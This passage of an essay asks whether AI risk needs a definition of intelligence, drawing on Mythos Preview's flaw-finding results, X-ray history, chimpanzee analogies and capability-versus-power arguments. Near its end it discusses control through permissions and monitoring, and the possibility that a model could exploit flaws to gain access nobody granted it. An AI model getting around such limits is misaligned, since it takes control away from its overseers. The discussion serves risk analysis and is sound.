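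Measuring the lead in months avoids having to decide what an index point is worth, but the result depends on how the trend is projected. Epoch extended it as a straight line. If the trend was already curving upwards, the lead would be smaller.

The best models had nearly mastered every test Epoch had for finding flaws, so Epoch looked at effects instead. Twenty-one notable organisations had disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May.

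However, people were also searching much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. A 262 per cent increase means 3.6 times as many flaws, and if the organisations put in four times as much effort looking for them, an older model might have done just as well. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite human researchers.

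Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Earlier models were already very good at it, and the new model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and the same budget. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. His complaint about secrecy is fair, since outsiders cannot check a count of flaws they cannot see. But his denial concerns finding flaws, and the scores for exploiting them came partly from tests that others ran.

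Neither kind of evidence is a record of harm, but such a record has begun to accumulate for AI in general. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These cases show that AI can help attackers in practice, but they would be evidence about Mythos only if investigators traced them to it.

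### Fires and chimpanzees

A hacking tool is far from superintelligence, and most warnings about superintelligence concern a machine that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares defend talking about superintelligence in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page on their book's website. If you are caught in a forest fire and don't understand the chemistry of combustion, they write, "You burn all the same." People also lit fires long before they understood combustion, and companies might likewise build a very intelligent machine without knowing what intelligence is.

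The page treats "intelligence" as a label for something that people have observed but do not yet understand well. For example, over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Whatever explains this difference involves human brains, and it gave humans control over the planet's fate.

The fire example is a good answer to anyone who infers that a thing is harmless because nobody can define it, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is a real danger. A sceptic can point out that people had seen forests burn, and by 1896 had seen hands burned by X-rays, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. On this view, the missing definition matters more for AI than it did for X-rays, because a doctor could show people an injury, while someone who warns about superintelligence can only use the word and has no example to point to.

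Yudkowsky and Soares can point to machines that already exceed people in narrow domains, such as chess, and they ask what would happen if a machine did so in scientific research or strategy. They can also point to the power that humans already have over chimpanzees, which anyone can observe.

This reply counts against the claim that the danger is unlike anything ever observed, but it rests on a single case, and people disagree about what caused it. In Velikov's summary, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. History gives them some support. Humans have probably had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time they had no farms, guns or chainsaws. If tools made the difference, people may be able to keep control of a clever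 machine by keeping control of the tools.

A defender of the analogy can answer that inventing tools and teaching others to use them are mental abilities, and that chimpanzees lived among the same sticks and stones. An AI could also start with the tools people have already made, many of which AI agents already use, instead of repeating the slow history of inventing them. This seems right, but the dispute is then about whether people could stop a capable machine from getting tools. The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle that, because chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or decide what they had access to.

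Radiation research shows how arguing from other species can mislead. In 1927 the zoologist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and scientists assumed the same was true of people. After the Second World War, damage to future generations became one of their main worries. But a study of babies born in Hiroshima and Nagasaki found no clear sign of it, while leukaemia increased among the survivors themselves. The fly experiments gave good reason to worry about small doses but were a poor guide to the form the harm would take. Human dominance over chimpanzees may be a similarly poor guide to what a powerful AI would do.

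Yudkowsky and Soares's case also rests on four claims that they leave to later chapters of their book: that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, that nobody would have intended those ends, that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources people need, and that the machines could build their own infrastructure. Any of these claims could be false, and a sceptic would do better to challenge them than to ask for a definition.

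### Existing, known, compared and managed

Writers who insist on definition and measurement often run together four things that make different demands:

| For a danger to | What it takes | X-rays | AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| exist | nothing that people know or measure | from 1895 | from whenever a model had the ability |
| be known | evidence of an effect and of its cause | 1896 to 1900 | tests, flaws found and some attacks |
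| be compared with other risks | an estimate of how much harm, and how often | after 1945 | no agreed estimate |
| be managed | a way to reduce the harm and a sign that it is working | partly from about 1900, common dose limits from 1934 | partly, by restricting access and repairing software |

The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, makes the strongest demand for a definition. It argues that you can't measure something you can't define, and that without measurement you can't reliably track progress or identify potential risks. It compares this to saying that something "moved 5" without giving a unit, which would make a speed limit impossible to enforce.

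The part about identifying risks is wrong, because the man with the lead shield recognized the danger of X-rays before it could be measured. The part about tracking is much better. To say that a danger has grown since last year, people need something they can check the same way both times, and "intelligence" alone does not provide it. It need not be a unit, though. For example, a British law of 1865 kept steam carriages slow partly by requiring a man to walk ahead of them with a red flag. The textbook soon turns from intelligence to capabilities, meaning what a system can do, how well, and over what range of tasks. It quotes the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, who advises people to avoid the word "intelligence" when they discuss AI risks, partly because others dismiss the risks on the ground that the word is not well defined.

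José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines, made a more careful claim on the Cambridge Blog in 2017, that "we cannot go too far" about the perils of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence. But he agreed that people should be wary of truly intelligent systems with autonomy, and mentioned a long history of intelligence and domination. In his view the crucial issue was how unequally intelligence is distributed, which is hard to discuss without some way of comparing very different minds.

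He is right that discussion without measurement soon stalls. If one person thinks a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and another thinks it would be about as disruptive as the internet, neither can show the other a number. But a unit of intelligence would not be enough to settle the disagreement. Measuring X-rays in roentgens did not show how dangerous they were compared with mining or driving. That comparison needed a common scale, deaths, which work on the roentgen could not supply. Researchers had to follow about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, estimate their doses and count their deaths. The international commission on radiation did not justify its limit for workers by a comparison with fatal accidents in safe industries, about one death a year for every 10,000 workers, until 1977.

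Nobody can study superintelligence by counting past deaths, so any comparison with pandemics or nuclear war is a matter of judgement for now. The lack of such data also gives Hernández-Orallo's call for better measurement more force than it would have had in 1896. Radiologists learned from one another's injuries how to protect themselves. But if the first serious injury from a superintelligence were a permanent loss of control, nobody could write the safety rules afterwards, so people would need tests that warn them earlier.

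Narayanan and Kapoor complain that "slippery concepts" such as intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They instead divide intelligence into capability and power. Two copies of the same model have the same capability, but if one can only answer questions and the other can move money between a bank's accounts, the second has more power. People can therefore make a system safer without making it less capable, by auditing and monitoring it, adding automatic cut-offs, and giving it only the access it needs.

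Anthropic did something of this kind when it limited who could use Mythos Preview, and the Sanders–Casar bill's test of whether a system could disempower humanity also concerns power. For managing today's AI systems, questions about power are better than asking how intelligent a system is, because an engineer can answer many of them by looking at a list of permissions. But a system's power can be separated from its capabilities only while it stays within those permissions. A model that is good at exploiting flaws may be able to gain access that nobody gave it, so engineers who rely on limited access also have to test how well the model can get around the limits.
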